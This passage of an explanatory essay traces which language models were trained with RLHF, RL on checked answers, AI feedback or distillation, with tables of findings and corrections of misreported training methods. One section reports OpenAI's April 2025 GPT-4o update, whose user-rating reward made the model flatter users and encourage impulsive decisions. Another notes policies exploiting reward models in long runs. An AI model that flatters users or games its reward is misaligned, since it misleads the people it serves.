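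Bard is harder still to classify because Google changed the model behind it. The chatbot launched in March 2023 on a version of LaMDA, and later ran on PaLM 2 and then Gemini. The LaMDA paper came out more than a year before the launch, so it can't show that Google trained Bard without RL. Touvron and colleagues write that ChatGPT, Bard and Claude were all "heavily fine-tuned to align with human preferences". But they worked for a competitor, and the phrase could also describe supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so only Google's own documents on Bard could settle whether it was trained with RLHF.

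According to the model card in *Gemini* (2023), Google applied supervised fine-tuning to the first Gemini models, from December 2023, and then used the resulting models as the starting point for reward model training and RLHF. The card covers the versions behind the Gemini apps and the service for software developers.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google had by then increased the computation it used for RL and was focusing on verifiable rewards and rewards generated by models. It still trained reward models, so both generations of Gemini may have used RLHF, but RLHF made up a much smaller part of the later generation's training.

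### The findings by date

The table gives the narrowest finding that the documents support for each system.

| Date | System | Finding | Who or what judged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2019 | GPT-2 versions for style and summaries | RLHF | Scale AI workers | Ziegler and colleagues |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | No fine-tuning of any kind | Nobody | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| Sept 2020 | OpenAI's summarising models | RLHF | Hired labellers | Stiennon and colleagues |
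| Dec 2021 | WebGPT, main models | Imitation, then best-of-n | Hired labellers, through a reward model | Nakano and colleagues |
| Jan 2022 | LaMDA | Supervised fine-tuning, filtering and ranking | Crowdworkers | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | RLHF | OpenAI's contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | RLHF | Crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues, April 2022 |
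| Sept 2022 | Sparrow | RLHF | Raters, on preferences and rules | Glaese and colleagues |
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT at launch | RLHF | OpenAI's trainers | OpenAI's launch post |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | RLHF, plus RL from AI feedback on safety | Labellers and GPT-4 classifiers | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| March 2023 | First Claude models | Not settled by Anthropic's 2022 papers | Not settled | Needs a document on the version |
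| March 2023 | Bard at launch | Not settled by the LaMDA paper | Not settled | Needs Google's documents on Bard |
| March 2023 | Alpaca and Vicuna | Imitation only, by the usual accounts | Nobody | Developers' own pages, to be checked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | RLHF, with rejection sampling and PPO | Meta's annotators, plus public datasets | Touvron and colleagues |
| Oct 2023 | Zephyr | DPO on fixed pairs | GPT-4 | *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, on Zephyr's setup |
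| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0, apps and developer versions | RLHF | People, as the label implies | *Gemini* |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | RLHF only if repeated rejection sampling counts as RL | People, through a reward model | Meta's Llama 3 paper |

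## Language models of 2025 and 2026: several kinds of reward in one model

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on two kinds of reward, one learned from people's judgements and one given by a GPT-4 classifier. Developers have since added rewards from programs that check answers, run code and score work in simulated software, and one model may learn from all of them. Labelling a recent model's training as either RLHF or RL is therefore often misleading, because the source of the reward can change between training stages or even between prompts.

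### R1-Zero and the answer key

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, and described both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained them differently, though people often confuse them.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. DeepSeek skipped SFT and trained it using RL with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, while code had to pass a set of tests. The program also gave a format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags.

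DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million in total, and nobody had to judge any of them. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words that suggest rechecking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

DeepSeek did not use reward models in this training because it had seen policies exploit them during long runs. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

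R1-Zero was trained with RL but not RLHF. It may still have picked up some effects of RLHF from its pretraining data, which DeepSeek acknowledges included web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, and people contributed much more to its training.

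| Stage | Data | What the model learned from | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT | Thousands of reasoning examples | Imitation | Rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning and checked model-written versions |
| First RL run | Problems with checkable answers | Answer checks and a language reward | No judging during the run |
| Second SFT | 804,745 examples | Imitation | Checked some of the model-written reasoning |
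| Second RL run | Checkable problems, with general requests added for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Answer checks, the language reward and two reward models | Possibly labelled replies as safe or unsafe |

The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. If the model reasons in 200 words, 180 of them English, and correctly answers an English question, it earns 1 for the answer and 0.9 for the language, or 1.9 in total. The same answer reasoned entirely in English would earn 2.0. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek used it because people find the resulting reasoning easier to read. The reward therefore reflects a human preference, but it is a written rule, like the points for events in OpenAI Five's reward.

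About 600,000 of the examples in the second SFT stage came from rejection sampling: DeepSeek generated answers with the model from the first RL run and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, compared it with a reference answer. Another 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing and translation.

DeepSeek also used these roughly 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Their names contain "R1", but DeepSeek used no RL on them. One started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so its training history includes any RL Meta used.

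### Whose preferences R1 learned

DeepSeek writes that it used reward models in the last stage of R1's training "to capture human preferences". The helpfulness reward model was trained on judgments by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people, so this is RL from AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because models may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000 pairs for training.

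DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written replies, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. In describing the dataset, DeepSeek doesn't say whether people or a model applied the labels. If people did, the safety part of the reward meets the narrow definition of RLHF. If a model did, none of R1's reward came from human judgements.

GRPO makes it easy to mix such different rewards because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. It never directly compares a mark of 0 or 1 for a mathematics answer with a reward model's score for a poem.

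The last stage improved chat the most. R1's score on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. GPT-4 judged both chat tests, so these figures don't directly measure what people liked. The stage also introduced new kinds of prompt, so the reward models may not have caused all of the improvement.

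DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because longer training caused problems. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Karpathy had predicted this kind of early stopping.

The claim that "R1 was trained without human feedback" is therefore true of R1-Zero's reward but unproven for R1. Human annotators reviewed some of the model-written reasoning that R1 was trained to imitate, but their work selected examples for SFT and did not supply a reward. DeepSeek trained R1 with RL on checked answers, and briefly on another model's preferences and on safety labels of unstated origin.

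### Olmo 3, with its data in public

Readers can learn only so much about R1's safety labels from its paper, detailed as it is. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) avoided most of this problem with Olmo 3, released in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published the training data, the code and a copy of the model after each training stage, so outsiders can inspect the examples themselves.

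*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions of the model. "Think" writes out its reasoning before answering, and "Instruct" answers directly. Both go through the same training sequence.

| Stage | Data | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix: up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages and academic PDFs | The next token |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix: 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, code and reasoning | The next token |
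| Long-context training | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix: 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size | The next token |
| SFT | Dolci Think SFT or Dolci Instruct SFT | Example answers |
| DPO | Dolci Think DPO or Dolci Instruct DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers |
| RL | Dolci Think RL or Dolci Instruct RL | Mainly automatic checks |

The Instruct version's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set alone contains about 2.15 million examples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a creativity study that reused the set.

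For the DPO stage, Ai2 built its preference pairs with a method called Delta Learning. As commonly described, the method takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody has to compare the two. If this description fits all of the data, Olmo 3's preference training did not use people's judgements. Ai2 also adjusted the lengths of answers in the Instruct pairs to encourage short replies.

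Ai2 labels the last stage RLVR, but for Think it extended the method to general chat. A program can't check whether a chat reply is good, so something else must have scored those replies, probably a language model acting as judge. If so, the stage included AI feedback, which the label "RLVR" doesn't indicate. Readers can check this in the released code.

A third version, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The base model had already been trained on worked examples, because Ai2 deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining data. The Olmo team warns that test questions can leak into pretraining data, and that RL with a meaningless reward may then appear to work as well as RL with a real one. It therefore removed any RL-Zero prompts that overlapped with the earlier training data.

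Other researchers have rerun parts of the process, which they could not have done from a system card alone. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated the SFT, DPO and RL stages on the Instruct datasets. Its RL run lasted 450 steps, with eight answers per prompt.

Newer open models have similar records. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes Instella-MoE, a model trained on AMD chips. Its developers released copies from the SFT, DPO and RL stages, along with the code and data mixtures. RL does not always come last, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, RL, DPO and then a final alignment stage.

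### Reinforcement learning in simulated tasks

A model answers a mathematics problem once, but using software takes many steps. To train models to use software, developers build simulated tasks called environments. The model calls a tool, receives the result and decides what to do next. At the end, a program checks whether the model achieved the goal. This training is closer to learning an Atari game than to InstructGPT's training on single answers, because the environment responds to what the model does.

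NVIDIA trained its open model Nemotron 3 Super in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the training used 21 environment configurations and 1.2 million complete attempts. The guide is a secondary source, so these numbers are worth checking against NVIDIA's own report. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company's overview of the model family, lists environments for mathematics, competitive programming, software engineering, search and tool use, among others.

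For a smaller relative, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA built one environment that simulated a server offering the model various tools. In each batch the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks. After this training, its score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, rose from about 48 to 56. The test breaks each task into several claims that the answer should support, and an answer needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. An answer that fully supported four of five claims would score 0.8 and pass.

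Nemotron 3 Super also had a stage that NVIDIA calls RLHF. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA first ran RL with verifiable rewards across all of its general environments at once. It then ran RL on software engineering separately, because attempts at those tasks take much longer, and finished with RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Descriptions of the model as trained by RL in simulated tasks and as trained with RLHF can both be accurate, since they refer to different stages.

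*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage of RL in which NVIDIA sent each answer to either a checking program or a reward model, depending on the environment. One update to the weights could therefore combine RLVR on a programming problem with RLHF on a request for advice, so the stage as a whole cannot be classified as only one or the other.

NVIDIA's use of the term "RLHF" needs checking too. In the RLHF stage for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, the scores came from a "generative" reward model, a language model that writes its evaluation as text. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron with a penalty on reasoning, to save tokens. The stage is RLHF in the narrow sense only if the reward model was trained on people's choices, and the stage's name doesn't show whether it was.

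### Specialists merged into one model

Many developers in 2026 also train several specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for programming, and then teach a single model to behave like whichever specialist suits the prompt. Xiaomi described this method in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) and called it multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

In ordinary distillation the student imitates text that a teacher has finished. Here the student writes the text, and the teacher assesses every token of it. In a simple version, the reward for a token v after the text h is

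log [p_teacher(v | h) / π_student(v | h)]

For example, the student might write "suppose" in a proof after giving the word a probability of 20%. If the mathematics teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is log 3, or about +1.10, and training makes the word more likely in that position. If the student writes "clearly" after giving it a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.30.

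The average of this reward over the student's own text is the negative of the KL divergence between the student and its specialist teacher. On-policy distillation resembles InstructGPT's KL penalty, but it compares the model being trained with the specialist instead of the SFT model, and the penalty can be the entire training objective.

The student gets feedback on every token, whereas R1-Zero got its rewards only after finishing an answer. The method is also practical because only one teacher needs to assess each piece of text, however many teachers there are.

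Developers differ on whether to add other rewards to the teachers' feedback when they merge specialist models into one. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Xiaomi's method can mix the teacher's feedback with rewards for correct results. The survey also reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4. The developers of Solar Open 2 used twelve teachers and no other rewards. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that RL on checked answers has already shaped each specialist's probabilities, so adding the same reward again would be largely redundant. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO, with the checking programs switched off.

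Xiaomi calls the merging process RL. The name is reasonable when the student writes its own text and training raises the reward for the tokens it chose. Other versions are closer to supervised learning. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which merges four specialists, compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and groups all other tokens together. The student still writes the text, but training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's without scoring the token it picked.

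In either version, people judge nothing while the specialists are being merged. A statement that the final model "was trained with RLHF" could then mean that:

- the developer used RLHF on the student before the merger;
- the developer used RLHF on one or more of the teachers, and the student learned their habits;
- the developer used RLHF on the merged model afterwards.

The second case is the only one in which the final model was not itself trained with RLHF. Human judgements influenced it through its teacher, as with any model distilled from an RLHF model, but it learned from the teacher's assessments instead of the teacher's finished answers.

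The teachers can also differ from one another. In Xiaomi's results, the best teacher for a given test was sometimes a model trained with RL, sometimes one trained with SFT, and sometimes the student itself. NVIDIA says that the joint RLVR and RLHF stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super provided the foundation for developing specialist teachers. Saying that NVIDIA used RLHF on the model from which it developed the specialists is therefore more precise than saying "trained with RLHF".

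### When users' ratings entered the reward

Closed models probably mix rewards in similar ways, though their developers rarely explain how. OpenAI gave one of its fullest explanations after a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

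OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual training process. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", then runs RL with rewards from several sources. These rewards may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update introduced "an additional reward signal based on user feedback", drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

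OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.95. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.78 to 0.67. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by about 0.78 to 0.60, even though the scores haven't changed. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

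OpenAI called this an early assessment and named the model's memory of past conversations as another possible contributor. The company's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

Using the ratings as a reward was RLHF in the narrow sense, because people's judgements of ChatGPT's replies affected the reward. But these people were ordinary users without instructions, unlike the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT. Users who gave a thumbs-up were also rating a single reply, while the contractors had to compare several.

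It is less clear when OpenAI started using ratings in this way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought the April update was the first with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI, in its earlier post about the incident (reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), described user ratings as part of how it teaches its models in general. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings, but not as a separate reward.

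### What the newest system cards establish

Official documents on the newest closed models rarely go beyond a sentence or two on rewards. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal.

xAI's is the most specific. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trained the model with SFT and "reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* repeats the phrase; SpaceXAI is another name for xAI. "Human" reward signals are probably people's judgements of the model's replies, which would make part of the training RLHF. "Synthetic" could refer to AI judges, checking programs or both, and the phrase gives no proportions.

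SpaceXAI discloses that it gave Grok 4.6 extra training on anonymised records of work in Cursor, a programming tool. Those records could have served as demonstrations, if the model imitated code that programmers wrote, or as judgements, if training rewarded the kinds of suggestion that programmers accepted. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but that figure doesn't show where the reward came from.

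Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of training. That phrase doesn't establish how Google used the preferences, or whether it based a reward on them. The same sentence appears in Google's training summary for Gemma 4, a family of open models, so it is probably standard text. A newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, has its own entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, updated on 13 October 2026. Claims about Argon should rest on that card rather than the Gemini 3 Pro card.

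Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not attribute the preferences to people. They could have come from people, AI systems or both, since Anthropic trained a reward model on both human and AI comparisons as early as 2022. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, as trained to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution. This description gives the aim of the training but not the method, so it does not show whether an AI judge applied those values, as in Constitutional AI. Neither document establishes how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5.

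OpenAI's wording has changed little since o3. The system card *GPT-5.5* again says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through RL, and that some training data came from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't specify whether the grader was a person, a reward model, an AI judge or a program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists human-generated text and synthetic data, but human-generated text need not include judgements of the model's outputs.

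According to *GPT 6*, a commentator's page that tracks the model, OpenAI paused its RL on 14 August 2026 and resumed it on 28 August. If this is correct, OpenAI was running RL that summer, but the dates don't show what reward it used.

### The findings for 2025 and 2026

The table separates rewards that the developer identified from those it left open.

| Model | Kind of reward | RLHF in the narrow sense? | Document |
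|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Checked answers and format | No | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Checked answers, language, AI-judged helpfulness and safety labels | Only if people labelled the safety data | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Small models distilled from R1 | None from DeepSeek; imitation only | Not by DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Several signals, including users' ratings | Yes, in part | OpenAI's account of the update |
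| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | DPO pairs, then mainly automatic checks | No, if the usual account of the data is right | Ettinger and colleagues, with public data and code |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists' assessments of each token, possibly with rewards for results | Not during the merger | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Checked results in simulated tasks, then a stage labelled RLHF | Yes, if people's choices trained the reward model | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
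| Solar Open 2 | Checked answers for the specialists, then their assessments of each token | Not in these stages | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
| Grok 4.5 | "Human and synthetic reward signals" | Probably, in part | SpaceXAI's model card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | RL, with human preferences used in an unspecified way | Not settled | Google DeepMind's model card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not settled by the Gemini 3 Pro card | Not settled | Needs its own model card |
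| Claude Opus 5 | RL with preference data of unspecified origin | Not settled | Anthropic's training data summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not settled by the Opus 5 summary | Not settled | Needs its own system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | RL with an unidentified grader | Not settled | OpenAI's safety overview |

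## How published accounts misreport training methods

Wrong accounts of a model's training can spread even when the developer has published the facts. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002, a model it sold to software developers, to imitate good answers, without any RL. In 2022 many researchers nevertheless believed that OpenAI had used RLHF on it.

### OpenAI's paper and OpenAI's product

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced on 27 January 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API, the service through which other companies' programs send prompts to its models. In the main text, OpenAI called RLHF its "core technique" for training InstructGPT and described three steps: collecting demonstrations, training a reward model and fine-tuning with PPO.

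OpenAI added in a footnote that the InstructGPT models on its API were "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback data. It had trained them with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a later publication.

Few readers seem to have noticed the footnote. In their March 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues used the name InstructGPT for models they had trained with PPO, but OpenAI's customers were already using different models with the same name. Many people therefore assumed that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were the models in the paper.

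OpenAI later listed its models' training methods on a web page called "Model index for researchers". It has since taken the page down, but other researchers had copied the entries. According to an appendix to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this method FeedME, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands as "Feedback Made Easy".

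| Model | Starting point | Method | RLHF in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, in the paper | GPT-3 | SFT, then PPO against a reward model | Yes |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci, the largest GPT-3 | FeedME | No |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, which had also learned from computer code | FeedME | No |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | PPO against reward models that learned from people's comparisons | Yes |

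Scale AI, which supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, also called it a "true" RLHF model, unlike its predecessor, in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published when the model came out on 28 November 2022.

Even that post can now be confusing, because Scale AI shortened the names to "davinci-002" and "davinci-003". OpenAI later gave the name davinci-002 to a different model, which replaced the original davinci (*GPT-4 API general availability*). In the same notice, OpenAI called another replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, "an InstructGPT-style model". That label alone doesn't identify the training method, because OpenAI had used the InstructGPT name for models trained with and without RLHF.

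OpenAI used RLHF to train the InstructGPT models described in its 2022 paper, but it made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had given the top rating.

### What repetitive answers can show

The belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF spread further because the model behaved as people expected an RLHF model to. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, written under the name janus by an employee of the AI safety company Conjecture, came out on 8 November 2022 with a title that originally ended in "due to RLHF". "Mode collapse" means that a model loses variety and keeps producing a few particular outputs.

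When janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it replied each time, in almost the same words, that there was no single answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. If janus changed part of a reply and let the model continue, the text usually returned to a similar ending. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model gave 97 by far the highest probability, whereas davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly.

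Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, didn't bring the variety back. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

RLHF was a reasonable guess. Pretraining teaches a model to match the whole range of text that people write, while RL favours whatever scores highest. Suppose a model initially gives each of the 101 integers the same probability, and a reward model scores 97 higher than the others by 0.1. With β at 0.02, as for InstructGPT, the best policy multiplies the odds of 97 by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148. This raises the probability of 97 from 1% to about 60%, which is within the 10% to 70% range that the top number usually had in janus's tests.

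But imitation can produce the same result. If 60% of the example answers to such requests gave the number 97, a model that imitated them perfectly would also give 97 with 60% probability, so nobody could tell the two models apart by asking them for numbers.

After publishing *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus heard from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and then found OpenAI's footnote. In a correction at the top of the post, janus admits to not remembering how the assumption came to be treated as fact, describes months of conversations with dozens of people in which nobody objected, and apologises for helping to spread the mistake. The rest of the post still attributes mode collapse to RLHF, so quoting it without the correction repeats the error.

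*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. The preference for 97 on janus's first prompt disappeared in that model. The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probabilities more evenly. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two fine-tuned models.

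In one of janus's stranger examples, a story about a lawyer hired by the chatbot LaMDA, text-davinci-002 kept making the lawyer leave almost at once. The original davinci, which had no fine-tuning, also did this in about six of ten attempts. However, the researchers ran davinci at a low temperature, which reduces variety by itself.

These tests don't rule out that RLHF reduces variety. One reader objected that measuring entropy one token at a time would miss some kinds of repetition, since a model can choose freely among words at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The same reader found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poems. The researchers also acknowledged that, in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, RLHF made the model's probabilities less accurate as estimates of how often it was right.

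Some of the differences that janus saw between davinci and text-davinci-002 could also have come from the base model, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002.

RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, reportedly said that the top-rated answers it was trained on came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate their behavior, as in distillation.

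The Conjecture researchers doubted this because text-davinci-003 didn't share the preference for 97. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 later, so it probably didn't write the answers, and an earlier RLHF model could have behaved differently. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing which models OpenAI used, and they can't easily run new tests because OpenAI told customers to replace all three text-davinci models by 4 January 2024.

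Loss of variety in a model's output is poor evidence that the model was trained with RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes it as a side effect of both RLHF and instruction-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers.

Long answers are not reliable evidence that a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Scale AI asked for one-sentence summaries, text-davinci-003 wrote 42 words on average and text-davinci-002 wrote 23. This difference fits OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers, but a model trained to imitate long answers would also write long ones.

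### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

People were still arguing about OpenAI's conduct in February 2025, more than two years after janus publicised the mistake in a post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. In one forum discussion, a critic called the company's conduct a definitive case of lying. OpenAI had presented the models it was selling as trained with RLHF, and the critic challenged others to name anyone who had understood otherwise before the model index appeared. The critic said OpenAI had left the false impression uncorrected for ten months.

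Another reader replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model described in the paper. This reader agreed that the documentation was easy to misread and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to clear up the confusion, though some of its researchers had helped.

The footnote is the best evidence in OpenAI's defense, because in it OpenAI disclosed that the models on the API were trained with a different method. But "slightly different" was a poor description. Going by the model index, FeedME had no RL stage and used people's ratings only to select examples for the model to imitate. Even after finding the footnote, janus thought the method might not be so different from RLHF.

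The announcement was misleading because its main text described one training method, while OpenAI's customers got models trained with another. It was a lie only if someone at OpenAI meant to deceive readers, which its wording alone can't show.

### AlphaGo and DQN

Specialists also make mistakes about systems outside their main subject. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book about RLHF, Lambert contrasts PPO and similar algorithms with those that store past experience in a replay buffer. His example of the second kind is DQN, which he wrongly says was "used in popular projects such as AlphaGo". A copy of the page from 5 November 2026 still has this sentence, with no correction.

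Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's self-play stage used the policy gradient, so AlphaGo belongs on the same side of Lambert's contrast as PPO. He most likely wanted a familiar example and confused two famous DeepMind projects. His description does fit QZero, a later Go program.

The sentence in Lambert's book should say that DeepMind used DQN to play Atari games, and trained AlphaGo by imitation and then by policy-gradient self-play. The error doesn't affect whether AlphaGo was trained with RLHF, because its reward would have been the result of the game under either algorithm. It also doesn't make the book a bad source on RLHF, but it is a reason to use DeepMind's own paper as the source on AlphaGo.

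### The workers in Kenya

In January 2023 TIME published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation into the work of the outsourcing company Sama. Some accounts describe this work as RLHF. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* profiles Richard Mathenge, who labelled text at Sama. Right after describing his job, it introduces RLHF as a process in which "bots become smarter as humans label content".

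TIME described a different purpose, saying that OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a tool that could detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, summarised the project as building a content filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had helped develop a tool that tags problematic content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

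CMSWire's copy of the profile, *He Helped Train ChatGPT It Traumatized Him*, describes Mathenge's team sorting passages into categories such as "illegal" and "nonsexual", but doesn't mention anyone comparing two replies from a chatbot.

Sorting text into categories can be part of RLHF, as it was for DeepMind's Sparrow, but Sparrow's raters were judging replies that Sparrow had written. The workers at Sama instead labelled text from what BigDATAwire calls the "darkest recesses of the internet", and OpenAI used their labels for a filter, which can block a chatbot's reply without changing the chatbot's weights.

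A developer could also use such a detector to supply a reward, much as OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier when it trained GPT-4. We would need separate evidence to show that OpenAI did this with the labels from Kenya.

The word "label" probably caused the confusion, since it covers both tagging a violent passage and choosing the better of two answers. TIME added to the confusion with loose wording in a later article, which said that Mathenge and his colleagues had classified toxic material "to train ChatGPT to avoid parroting it". That sounds as if it describes the chatbot's own training.

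OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT mentions only "trainers", so it doesn't rule out that people at Sama did other work on the chatbot.

The evidence supports saying that workers at Sama in Kenya labelled violent and sexual text, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. This corrects only the description of the training method and doesn't affect TIME's findings about low pay and trauma.

### Who introduced RLHF

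Writers cite the InstructGPT paper for RLHF so often that some treat it as the origin of the method. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes RLHF as "first introduced in InstructGPT".

RLHF predates InstructGPT, contrary to some published accounts. In its InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" and cited the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues had also applied it to GPT-2 before InstructGPT.

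OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT was the first time it had applied its alignment research, meaning its work on making models do what people intend, to a product. The review's claim would be accurate if it read, "OpenAI first brought its research on RLHF to a product with InstructGPT, after earlier work on games and summaries." Keeping the words "its research on" is safer, given the footnote about the API models.

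### Causes and checks

Most of these mistakes have a cause that a reader can check for in a few minutes.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A shared word | "Labelling" covers both tagging toxic text and ranking a chatbot's answers | Find out what people judged, and what the developer trained on the result |
| A shared algorithm | OpenAI used PPO for both OpenAI Five and text-davinci-003 | Ignore the algorithm's name and find out what computed the reward |
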